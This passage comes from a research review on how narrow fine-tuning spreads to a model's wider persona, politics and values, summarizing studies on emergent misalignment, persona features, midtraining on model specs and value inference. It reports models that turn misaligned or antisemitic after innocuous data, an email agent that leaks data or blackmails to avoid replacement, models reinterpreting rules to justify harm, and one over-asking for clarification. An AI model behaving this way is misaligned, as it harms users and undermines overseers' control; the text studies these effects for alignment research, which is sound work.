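The modern assistant would almost never give 208 archaic names in a row, so the examples nearly rule it out. The examples are likely under both a nineteenth-century speaker and a speaker who is archaic only about birds, so the choice between them depends on the last term, which represents how easily training can reach each persona. Pretraining supplies many nineteenth-century speakers and presumably none who turn archaic only when naming birds. The researchers also cite a study of bad medical advice in which behaving badly only about medicine required larger changes to the model's parameters than behaving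 badly in general.

They developed this explanation after seeing the results, and it can't be used to predict how a new dataset will generalize. But if it is right, it creates a problem for anyone who trains a model on one person's outputs. Most people combine opinions in ways that few characters in the pretraining data do. Suppose a model is initially 1,000 times as likely to adopt the persona of a stock conservative economist as that of a particular economist who has the same views on tax but wants open borders. Answers about tax fit both equally well, so no number of them would change those odds. It would take about ten further answers, each twice as likely to come from the individual, to make the odds even.

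### Economics, country music and workplace policy

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested datasets of 50 to 200 examples, some modeled on ones a company might use. For economics, they had Claude answer 200 technical questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were in dry academic prose and didn't mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. Two music datasets contained 100 answers each, the first from someone who prefers country music and the second from someone who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. Smaller sets covered practical finance (62 examples) and workplace policy from the viewpoint of a diversity-minded consultant (50 examples). All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

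The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset and asked it about subjects its dataset didn't cover. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics moved answers on most topics to the right, including criminal justice and medicine, and left-leaning economics moved them to the left. Answers also shifted on everyday matters such as vacations and food, but hardly at all on neutral questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. The workplace data moved the model about 90% as far left as left-leaning economics did. The practical finance sets produced about three-quarters of the shift that the academic answers did.

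Graham and colleagues also asked each model 85 questions designed to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 designed to draw out extreme left-wing ones. The judge scored each answer from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training data | Right-wing questions | Left-wing questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
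| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Prefers country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Prefers pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The country-music model made antisemitic claims about Jewish power. Its training examples contained no politics, though some had a moral tone, such as one that recommends songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy" for children.

The politics of the training data don't fully explain the results in the table. The right-leaning economics model scored slightly higher on the left-wing questions than on the right-wing ones, and the balanced model matched its score on the right-wing ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 3, a smaller open model, training on balanced economics moved its answers on other topics further right (by 0.060) than training on right-leaning economics did (by 0.039). Some of the change may therefore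 come from training on confident economic prose of any kind, or from weakened safety training.

Questionnaires that people wrote and scored gave results similar to the judge model's, and the model trained on country music changed the most. On Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters to parties, GPT-4.1 originally agreed most with the Greens. After the training, its agreement with the AfD, the furthest-right party in the German parliament, rose from 24% to 89%.

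A language model wrote all of this training text, so Graham and colleagues also trained models on questions and answers published by think tanks. The right-leaning set had 147 from the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Tax Foundation, and the left-leaning set had 92 from two organizations. The average shifts were smaller, 0.07 to the right and 0.11 to the left, but the share of highly extreme answers rose from 0.4% to 24.7% with the right-leaning set and to 5.1% with the left-leaning one. Both sets are openly political, and the left-leaning one covers guns and immigration, which overlap with some of the test topics. Graham and colleagues take the result as evidence that human writing can cause the effect, but not as a measure of how far it spreads.

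### Five examples in a prompt

Graham and colleagues tested how much of the shift came from fine-tuning by putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and telling it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. The table shows the average shifts, with negative values for moves to the right.

| | Fine-tuned on 200 examples | Prompted with five |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, new economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 |
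| Right-leaning, ten other topics | About −0.2 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning, new economics questions | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Left-leaning, ten other topics | +0.21 | About +0.15 |

On economics, prompting produced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other topics, it still did so for the left-leaning answers but had almost no effect for the right-leaning ones. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so five left-leaning examples may only have reinforced that tendency.

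Graham and colleagues suggest using prompts to predict, with little compute, which way fine-tuning will push a model. The right-leaning economics results give little support for this, and another dataset contradicts it. Prompting with five answers from a snobbish lover of classical music moved the model left on all ten other topics, whereas fine-tuning on 149 such answers moved it slightly right on average. The comparison is also uneven, because the fine-tuned models saw many times more examples and went through them four times. Some of what the researchers call amplification may come from the extra data.

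In one case, prompting nearly matched fine-tuning. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in an earlier study to claim that it was conscious, it also expressed related preferences, such as for more power, in 31.5% of tests on average. The original model expressed them in 27.4% of tests when given ten examples in its prompt. At least some of the associations between claiming consciousness and these preferences must have existed before fine-tuning.

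### Persona features

Several groups have looked for these associations inside models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it most. Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice. They tested each one by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes, and narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

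In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this on four open models. Strengthening a single feature made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they selected had any such effect, but random features had almost none. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. This is good evidence that the misaligned behavior draws on characters in the model's pretraining data.

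Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The think-tank answers were human writing in question-and-answer form, and fine-tuning on them shifted a model's politics. These results suggest that the format matters more than who wrote the text, although one study measured misalignment and the other measured political lean. They also suggest that fine-tuning on someone's essays might affect a model's wider persona less than fine-tuning on the same opinions written as replies.

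In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a persona explains the spread. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how different each test question was from the training questions. The more different a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They argue that a model with an evil persona would be evil on every question. Rewriting bad advice as computer code with the same content also cut misalignment by about half, which would be odd if the model were responding to the adviser's character.

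Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single questions. They also compared the fine-tuned models with four models that were instructed to be evil. The average correlation for those four was only −0.08, but it combines strong correlations in opposite directions, ranging from −0.66 to +0.69. A persona could also be easier to trigger with questions like the ones that produced it. The results are therefore strong evidence against a complete change of character, but weaker evidence against a persona that appears more in some conversations than in others.

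### Predicting the spread

The role a model is playing when it learns a behavior also affects how widely the behavior spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, the assistant it plays without special instructions, which influences all its other roles. Training that changes the default should therefore have widespread effects, while training in a very different role should affect only that role.

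Researchers fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviors (such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user), 15 system prompts and two base models. A system prompt is a standing instruction that sets the model's role. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default. After training, they measured narrowness, which is how much more often the behavior appeared under the training prompt than under the others. The further a prompt moved the activity from its default, the narrower the behavior tended to be, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

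An intervention supports this account. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt much as it did by default, then trained it to flatter users under that prompt. The gap between the training prompt and the others was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. But a control step that hardly changed the prompt's distance from the default also reduced the gap, to 16.9, so distance isn't the whole explanation. The study measured spread across roles, not topics. It suggests that the newspaper editor's habits would spread least if the model learned them under an unusual prompt.

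Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied spread across topics. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and compared how often this behavior appeared there (*p*ᵢₙ) and on another topic (*p*ₒᵤₜ). The two rates lie close to a straight line after a probit transform, which converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve:

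Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ)

The transform Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0 and 90% into about 1.28. The slope β sets how strongly the rate for the second topic changes with the rate for the first. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 16% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, it would give unsafe repair advice 41% of the time.

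For each of 14 pairs of topics, one line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along its line, so a developer could usually reduce the spread only by teaching the behavior less well. The main exception was training only the last few layers, which let a model learn unsafe advice on one topic with less effect on others, though flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. On one pair of topics, OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were good for flattery but less reliable for unsafe advice.

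These formulas predict how much a known behavior will spread, but not which other behaviors will come with it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on each of 49 values separately and measured the effect on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Measures based on the model's internal activity predicted this better, with correlations of up to 0.45. One of these measures was the persona vector, the average difference in a model's activity between responses that show a trait and responses that show its opposite. A model's values therefore seem to change together in groups that are hard to predict from their descriptions.

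### The individual or the type?

A model would change on many subjects if it had learned a person's values, since those values affect what the person thinks about many subjects. It would also do so if it had only recognized a type of person, so this spread is not good evidence that the model has found the goals behind the examples. Someone who likes country music, for example, could hold any political view. If 2% of other people held some extreme opinion and country fans were twice as likely to hold it, 96% of the fans still would not.

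The model in the music experiment couldn't have discovered a real individual's politics, because a researcher and a language model wrote the answers together to represent a type of person. The answers didn't contain the extreme opinions. To address the objection that their political labels for musical tastes were only stereotypes, Graham and colleagues gave the music answers and other test material, without labels, to six models from different companies. The models' classifications matched the labels 92% of the time. Graham and colleagues point out that this shows the association is common in models' training data, not that people would agree with it.

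A survey comparison suggests that the country-music model had become something of a caricature. Graham and colleagues compared each model's answers to 1,506 opinion-poll questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After training on country music, the model's match with Democrats fell from 0.709 to 0.619, while its match with Republicans rose only from 0.662 to 0.677. The drop may be larger than the gain partly because a model that gives one-sided answers will match any large group poorly.

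The clearest evidence that added traits can come from a type is in *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented characters, each with two unrelated traits. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from keeping human friends. The researchers trained models on 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text, and then fine-tuned the models on answers that showed only one trait, such as the rubber-duck style. The second trait then appeared in 23% to 93% of test answers, depending on the character and the model. It didn't appear after training on the documents alone or after fine-tuning alone.

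The fine-tuning examples were the same whether or not a model had read about Ducky, so the hostility to friendship must have come from the documents. Fine-tuning on a similar trait, such as explaining science like a schoolteacher, produced the hostility at most 10% of the time. This shows that a model can acquire a trait that its demonstrations neither contain nor imply. The association was artificially strong, though, so it doesn't show that all spread works this way.

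Types don't explain everything either. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to prefer teams from the American South and another to prefer teams from coastal states. The training changed both models' political answers in much the same way, with no clear lean to the left or right. A political split between them would have been natural to expect, because *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT refused requests from self-declared fans of the Dallas Cowboys, a football team with a conservative following, much as it did requests from declared conservatives. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, or may have become less coherent.

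Some of the changes that spread from narrow fine-tuning aren't traits of any kind of person. Graham and colleagues found that models trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to choose right over left, clockwise over counterclockwise and starboard over port. Models trained on left-leaning economics moved the other way. A preference for clockwise isn't part of a conservative outlook, so the shift probably came from an association between words.

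### How to separate the two readings

A fair test needs people who don't fit the type. Researchers could recruit conservative and liberal fans of country music, train a separate model on each person's answers about music, and compare each model's political answers with that person's own. If the models trained on liberal fans gave answers as conservative as those trained on conservative fans, their politics would have come from the type. None of the studies above ran this test.

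If the music answers contain no hint of a person's politics, no learner could do better than guess from the type of person who gives such answers, and the test would show only that the data were uninformative. A more revealing test would include a few real clues, such as a fan's love of country songs about labor strikes, and check whether the model gives them enough weight. The researchers would also need to compare the fine-tuned model with the original model, told only in a prompt that the person prefers country to hip-hop. Fine-tuning would have taught the model something about the individual only if the fine-tuned model predicted that person's politics better than the prompted original did.

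Researchers could also test this question with the method from the Ducky experiment. They could give one copy of a model documents about a fictional country singer who campaigns for higher taxes, give another copy documents about one who campaigns against them, and then fine-tune both on the same real fan's answers about music. If the copies ended up with opposite views on tax, the difference would have come from the documents and not from the fan.

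A model that predicted someone's politics correctly might have learned their opinions but not the goal behind them. Suppose an economist opposes price controls because she wants people to be able to find housing. If she saw good evidence that a particular control had increased the supply of homes in one town, she would support keeping it there. A stereotypical free-market economist would still object. If a model fine-tuned on her articles were given the same evidence, its answer would help show whether it had learned her goal or only the positions she usually takes.

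## Examples that fit several values, and what reasons add

The economist's articles would fit both a concern for housing and a general dislike of price controls. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) built this kind of ambiguity into thousands of invented choices, then asked models about new choices where the explanations predict different answers. Other researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by teaching a model the reasons behind its training examples. This can change what a model learns from the same behavior, but someone has to know the reasons.

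### A value tied to a surface feature

Each item in the benchmark describes a user who repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants. The assistant the user picks always combines one value with one surface feature, such as formal language. The values come from Schwartz's list and from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic moral duties, which includes honesty and not harming others. The surface features are matters of taste that raters judged to be shallow. After the examples, the model gets a new pair of assistants with the surface features swapped and predicts which one the user would choose.

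In one item, the user is choosing an assistant for legal work. These are the options in its four examples and in the test:

| | What the assistant prioritizes | How often it gives feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in every example | Preventing harm | Frequently |
| Rejected in every example | Correcting past errors | Only when necessary |
| New option A | Preventing harm | Only when necessary |
| New option B | Correcting errors | Frequently |

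A model should predict option A if it infers that the user cares about preventing harm, and option B if it infers that the user likes frequent feedback. The benchmark scores models by how often their predictions follow the value.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value 30% of the time on average, over about 105,000 answers. Scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so every model followed the surface feature more often than the value. Larger models did no better. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model followed the value more often, and the average gap was 7 percentage points. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores may not apply to current models.

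Telling models in the prompt to go by the user's underlying values and not their shallow preferences raised the average slightly, to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this drew more attention to the surface features, which the models' written reasoning often mentioned.

Giving a model more examples barely changed the average score, which was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 40. This makes sense because every example fits both explanations, as the editor's cuts did. The score therefore measures which explanation a model favors to begin with, and is little evidence of how well it can work out a user's values from informative choices.

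### No human score to compare

Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials with people in three ways. First, 28 people rated whether pairs of options differed in deep values or in shallow preferences. For the features the benchmark uses, 91% of their non-neutral ratings matched the intended category. Next, 20 people were told which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice, and 91% of their predictions matched the intended answer. Finally, 21 people were asked which of two options combined a given value with a given feature, and they chose correctly 98% of the time.

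Models did about as well as people on the last two checks (95% and 99%), so they could recognize a value in an option once they knew what to look for. They had trouble only when they had to infer what a user cared about from past choices and predict the next one. People might have the same trouble, but nobody gave them this task, so we can't say whether 30% is unusually low.

Predicting option B in the legal item isn't clearly a mistake either. The assistant in option B works by "actively identifying and resolving any potential communication errors", which also sounds like a way to prevent harm. The difference in feedback is much easier to see. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. They also describe the perfect pairing of value and feature as a worst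 case. A real user's history would probably include a few choices that separate the two.

The benchmark also puts its examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning models on them. Fine-tuning on the same choices might produce a higher or lower score. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

### The same cheeses, two values

Some AI companies write a model spec, a document that describes how their models should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether first training a model on the reasons in a spec changes what it learns from the same fine-tuning examples. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which the model trains on many invented documents that discuss the spec.

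Their fine-tuning examples were chat transcripts in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no further reason. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same transcripts.

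The copies generalized differently to subjects that the cheese transcripts didn't cover. The one that had read about affordability preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Li and colleagues tested whether the documents alone could have produced these views by giving some copies the documents and ordinary instruction training but no cheese transcripts. These copies showed the intended values less strongly than the copies that also got the transcripts, which suggests that the documents influenced what the models learned from the transcripts.

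Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to reproduce this with six models. They calculated how much more the cheese transcripts changed a model's values when it had read the documents:

extra effect = (both − documents only) − (cheese only − neither)

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with only the cheese training, 60% with only the documents and 75% with both. The cheese training adds 5 points without the documents and 15 points with them, so the extra effect is 10 points. If the documents had added 20 points with or without the cheese training, the extra effect would be zero.

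Baines and colleagues measured 12 effects (two values in six models). Six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a clear effect for pro-American values (0.16) but none for affordability (−0.04). They had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained only one model per condition, so this isn't an exact replication. But the results suggest that documents about reasons only sometimes determine how a small model generalizes from ambiguous examples.

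### From conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The researchers wrote a spec that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained the models on documents about this spec, then on short conversations that followed it and included written-out reasoning. None of the conversations involved email or other tools.

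The table shows how often each model behaved harmfully. Baines and colleagues tested the released models again and got somewhat different results.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |
| The same, as Baines and colleagues measured it | 3% | 11% |

The drops from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% combine the effects of the documents and the conversations. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the documents, which was large for Qwen2.5 and much smaller for Qwen3, especially on the later measurement. With enough training conversations, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents.

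One of the researchers behind *Model Spec Midtraining* explains on LessWrong that the email experiment started from models that had already learned to chat, whereas the cheese experiment started from models that had only been pretrained. The newspaper would probably start from a finished assistant, so the email experiment is closer to its situation.

### Rules against explained rules

Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into more detailed ones until it was as long as the second.

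Both additions reduced harmful behavior by the email agent. They differed more in their effect on how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

A model can therefore generalize better either because it has learned a goal or because it has learned more rules. Suppose the newspaper gives its model a long list of rules about adjectives, loaded verbs, headlines and the choice of quotations. That model might handle most new stories as well as one that knows the editor wants neutrality. The two would differ mainly on cases the rules don't cover, or where following a rule defeats its purpose, as when a rule against adjectives removes "alleged" and makes an accusation read as fact.

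### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

Reasons can also appear in the fine-tuning examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant choosing not to misbehave in situations that closely resembled the tests. The misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

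They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, avoid deception and let humans make the final decision. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it discussed its ethics and values more often in the new ones. Training on the new transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%.

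Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparison supports this, but the two sets may differ in more than reasoning. An assistant told to be open and defer to humans might also report a problem it would otherwise have ignored, so the new transcripts might show better actions too. A stricter test would keep every action the same and change only the explanation.

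### Learning from giving advice

Another dataset contained no situations in which the assistant faced temptation. Instead, a user described an ethical problem of their own and asked for advice. Typically, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. Kutasov and colleagues made the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and conduct it wants from Claude, into sections.
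2. For these sections, they generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
5. Claude drafted a response, with an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%. Training on transcripts that resembled the tests took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehavior. It was trained only on examples of advising other people, yet it behaved better when it had to act for itself. This is some evidence that it had learned a principle, because the principle is the main thing the advice and the tests have in common.

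The researchers also left out individual steps to see which mattered. Without step 4, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, close to the original 22%. So advice about ethical problems did little by itself, and most of the benefit came from rewriting the responses to fit the constitution. The rewriting could have improved the reasoning, the recommendations or both, and this experiment doesn't show which.

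Kutasov and colleagues improved the results further by training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, the documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and that other laboratories might get different results.

### Does it matter what the reasons mean?

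Adding reasons to an example also adds words, which can help even when they don't give reasons. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to rate how natural, complete and relevant the responses in conversations were. The model did better in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality when each training rating came with an explanation. But it also improved with some kinds of random word sequences drawn from the explanations' vocabulary. The researchers suggest that the extra text keeps the model from fitting the training ratings too closely.

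That explanation can't fully account for the cheese experiment, because both copies received similar amounts of text and moved toward different values depending on what the text said. It is more of a concern for studies that compare examples with reasons to examples without them. A useful control would attach each reason to the wrong example. If a model trained on the mismatched reasons generalized just as well, it couldn't have been learning why each action was right.

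Reasons can also fail to limit a behavior to the situations that call for it. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification. Every training example involved an unclear request, so the dataset contained no cases where asking was pointless. The model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A model trained only on stories that needed an editor's changes might similarly learn to change every story.

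Google's researchers adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits improved the model's behavior on all four safety tests. Training on documents first improved results on most of the tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Early models could list the traits before reliably showing them in conversation.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well and another on the same number about fictional AIs that behave badly. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, both copies behaved similarly in most tests of chat and agent behavior. The documents described how fictional AIs acted and why, but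 didn't explain a spec for the model itself, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict the work with specs.

Unrelated training may also weaken what a model learned from documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that training on documents promoting compassion for animals lost its advantage after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training.

### When the examples contradict the reasons

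One person's record is unlikely to fit their reasons perfectly. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a few examples contradict the documents a model has read. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose by price or follow a charter, under which it checks whether crews are qualified and then favors those that have had the least work. Some models read documents about clerks who follow the charter, and others read about clerks who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches lead to the same crew.

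When the approaches later disagreed, the largest model usually followed the one it had read about. The charter version chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the training examples (2%) with ones that favored the other approach, those rates fell to 13% and 46%. The charter version still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

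Baines and colleagues treat this as a sign that midtraining is fragile, but it is partly the right response for a model that is supposed to learn from behavior. Only the 164 replacements distinguish the two approaches, and all of them favor the same one. If the newspaper's editor chose brevity in every case where it conflicted with neutrality, we would also conclude that the editor puts brevity first, even if the editor said otherwise.

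The result is more worrying if the contrary examples are mistakes. An editor who cares about neutrality may still let a slanted phrase through when busy. If the editor's other files don't distinguish neutrality from brevity, a few slips could determine what the model learns. A more balanced set of examples doesn't remove the problem. When 10% of the examples favored the charter and 10% favored profit, both models followed the approach they had read about less strongly than before.

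Contrary examples didn't always have such a strong effect. In the email test, Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's training conversations with ones that went against the spec. In the model that had read the documents, the rate of harmful behavior rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% in a model that hadn't read them.

In the trading world, reading about a rule also made models more likely to follow it, even when they never saw it applied in fine-tuning. Two of the charter's seven rules made no difference to any training assignment. Reading the documents raised the rate at which the largest model followed these two rules from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's rate from 26% to 37%. Many of the documents contained worked examples that used the rules, and the improvement was smaller when the researchers replaced those documents with general descriptions. An editor who tells the newspaper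 about an aim that never shows up in the files could therefore expect the model to pursue it only some of the time.

### When the reasons have to come from one person

In all of these training studies, the researchers chose the values first, wrote documents or examples to convey them, and then checked whether the model had learned them. The results show that a model can learn more than the form of its examples when someone supplies the reasons, but not that it can infer an individual's reasons from that person's outputs, which none of the studies tested. The spec supplied information that the examples lacked, much as knowing part of a person's reward can determine which of several rewards they have.

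Since the newspaper's files don't give the editor's reasons, the newspaper could have a language model guess them and write documents about its guesses, much as HumanLM describes the beliefs and goals behind a user's reply. If the model guesses brevity, the documents will attribute every cut to brevity, and the trained model may shorten text the editor would have left alone. If it guesses neutrality, the same files may produce a model that tones down slanted headlines. Tests on stories like those in the files wouldn't reveal a wrong guess.

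Asking the editor would be better, and it might not take much of the editor's time. Baines and colleagues' charter is three short articles, which language models expanded into more than 47,000 documents. Another model checked each document and rejected any that added a new basis for choosing a crew. This check was possible because the charter gives exactly one answer whenever a crew qualifies. But an editor's reasons leave gaps, and a language model that fills them will probably draw on what editors in general would say.

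The editor's account may also be wrong. Suppose the editor sincerely claims to want neutrality but cuts more from stories that flatter one party. A model that learned only the stated reason would treat both parties alike. The newspaper might want that from an assistant, and the editor might agree after seeing how uneven the cuts were. But the model would be worse at predicting the editor's next edits, which would be a flaw in a digital twin. The trading experiment suggests that a few edits that clearly show the favoritism could outweigh the stated reason. Either way, the model's behavior would depend on the mix of training data and wouldn't reveal what the editor cares about.

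An experiment could test whether one person's reasons help a model learn that person's goals. The editor would write down a reason for each change while making it. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the edits alone, a second on the edits with the editor's reasons, and a third on the edits with reasons from someone who would have made the same edits for a different purpose. All three would then predict the editor's later decisions, which would be kept out of training and would include cases like "failed to comment" and "alleged", where the possible goals would lead to different choices.

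If the editor's own reasons produced the best predictions, the model would have learned something about this editor from them that it hadn't learned from the edits. If the other person's reasons worked just as well, the improvement would probably have come from the extra text. If they worked even better, that would suggest the editor had misjudged their own motives.

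## Representing a person's goal and having it

Even a model that predicted the editor's decisions perfectly might represent the editor's goal without having that goal itself. Similarly, a detective who works out that a thief plans to steal a painting on Saturday night can predict where he will park and which alarm he will cut, but she uses that knowledge to stop him.

The argument that prediction brings goals ends with the premise that a model that encodes a goal will act on it. The detective example shows that this isn't true of people. It can't be true of language models in general either, because they often have to represent goals that conflict. For example, Linda and David want the same job, and a model that continues their story can't get it for both of them. A model can also endorse a goal and mostly ignore it, as one did with the charter in the trading experiment.

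A clone differs from the detective because its predictions become its actions. Suppose a robot carried out each move she predicted the thief would make. If her predictions were good, the robot would steal the painting, although she never wanted it to. Likewise, a goal that a clone represents only to predict the editor can still guide how it edits. A weaker form of the premise is therefore more plausible: a model that uses the editor's goal to predict the editor will act on that goal while imitating the editor. There are at least three accounts of whether this amounts to having the goal.

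### The model as a performer

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character and distinguish that character from the simulator, which is the language model together with the procedure that draws words from it. The simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, but a character can appear to have them if the simulator plays it convincingly. On this account, the newspaper's model plays an editor who wants neutrality.

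The model improvises its character rather than settling on one in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to 20 questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

The same could happen with the editor's goal. If the training stories fit both neutrality and brevity, the model might play an editor who wants neutrality in one conversation and brevity in the next. Researchers could distinguish this from imitation of a single erratic editor by having the model edit several sentences like "The minister failed to comment" in each conversation. An early edit for neutrality should make later ones more likely if the model settles on a character during each conversation, but should make little difference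 if it is imitating one erratic editor.

Shanahan and colleagues think role-play can do harm. They write that once an agent can send email or use a bank account, the distinction between playing a character that acts for itself and really acting for itself "starts to look a little moot". They also limit their account to models that have had only pretraining, and say it is unclear how far it applies after reinforcement learning. It might also fit a model fine-tuned on one editor's outputs less well, since that model plays the same part in every example.

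Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that earlier remarks about models not really having beliefs were about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not about metaphysics. The word fits best when someone can check whether a pot is full of water, then change what they say. It becomes more appropriate as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies. By the same standard, "wants neutrality" would better fit a clone that plays a recording to check a quotation than one that only returns edited text.

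### A goal that belongs to the character

Marks and colleagues also think language models simulate characters, but they give the character a larger role in explaining behavior. In their persona selection account, training selects and refines a character whose traits largely determine what the system does. They think it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the language model, but sensible to attribute them to the character, as we do with Linda and David. If the newspaper's model simulates a character who wants neutrality, knowing this should help us predict how the model will edit new kinds of stories.

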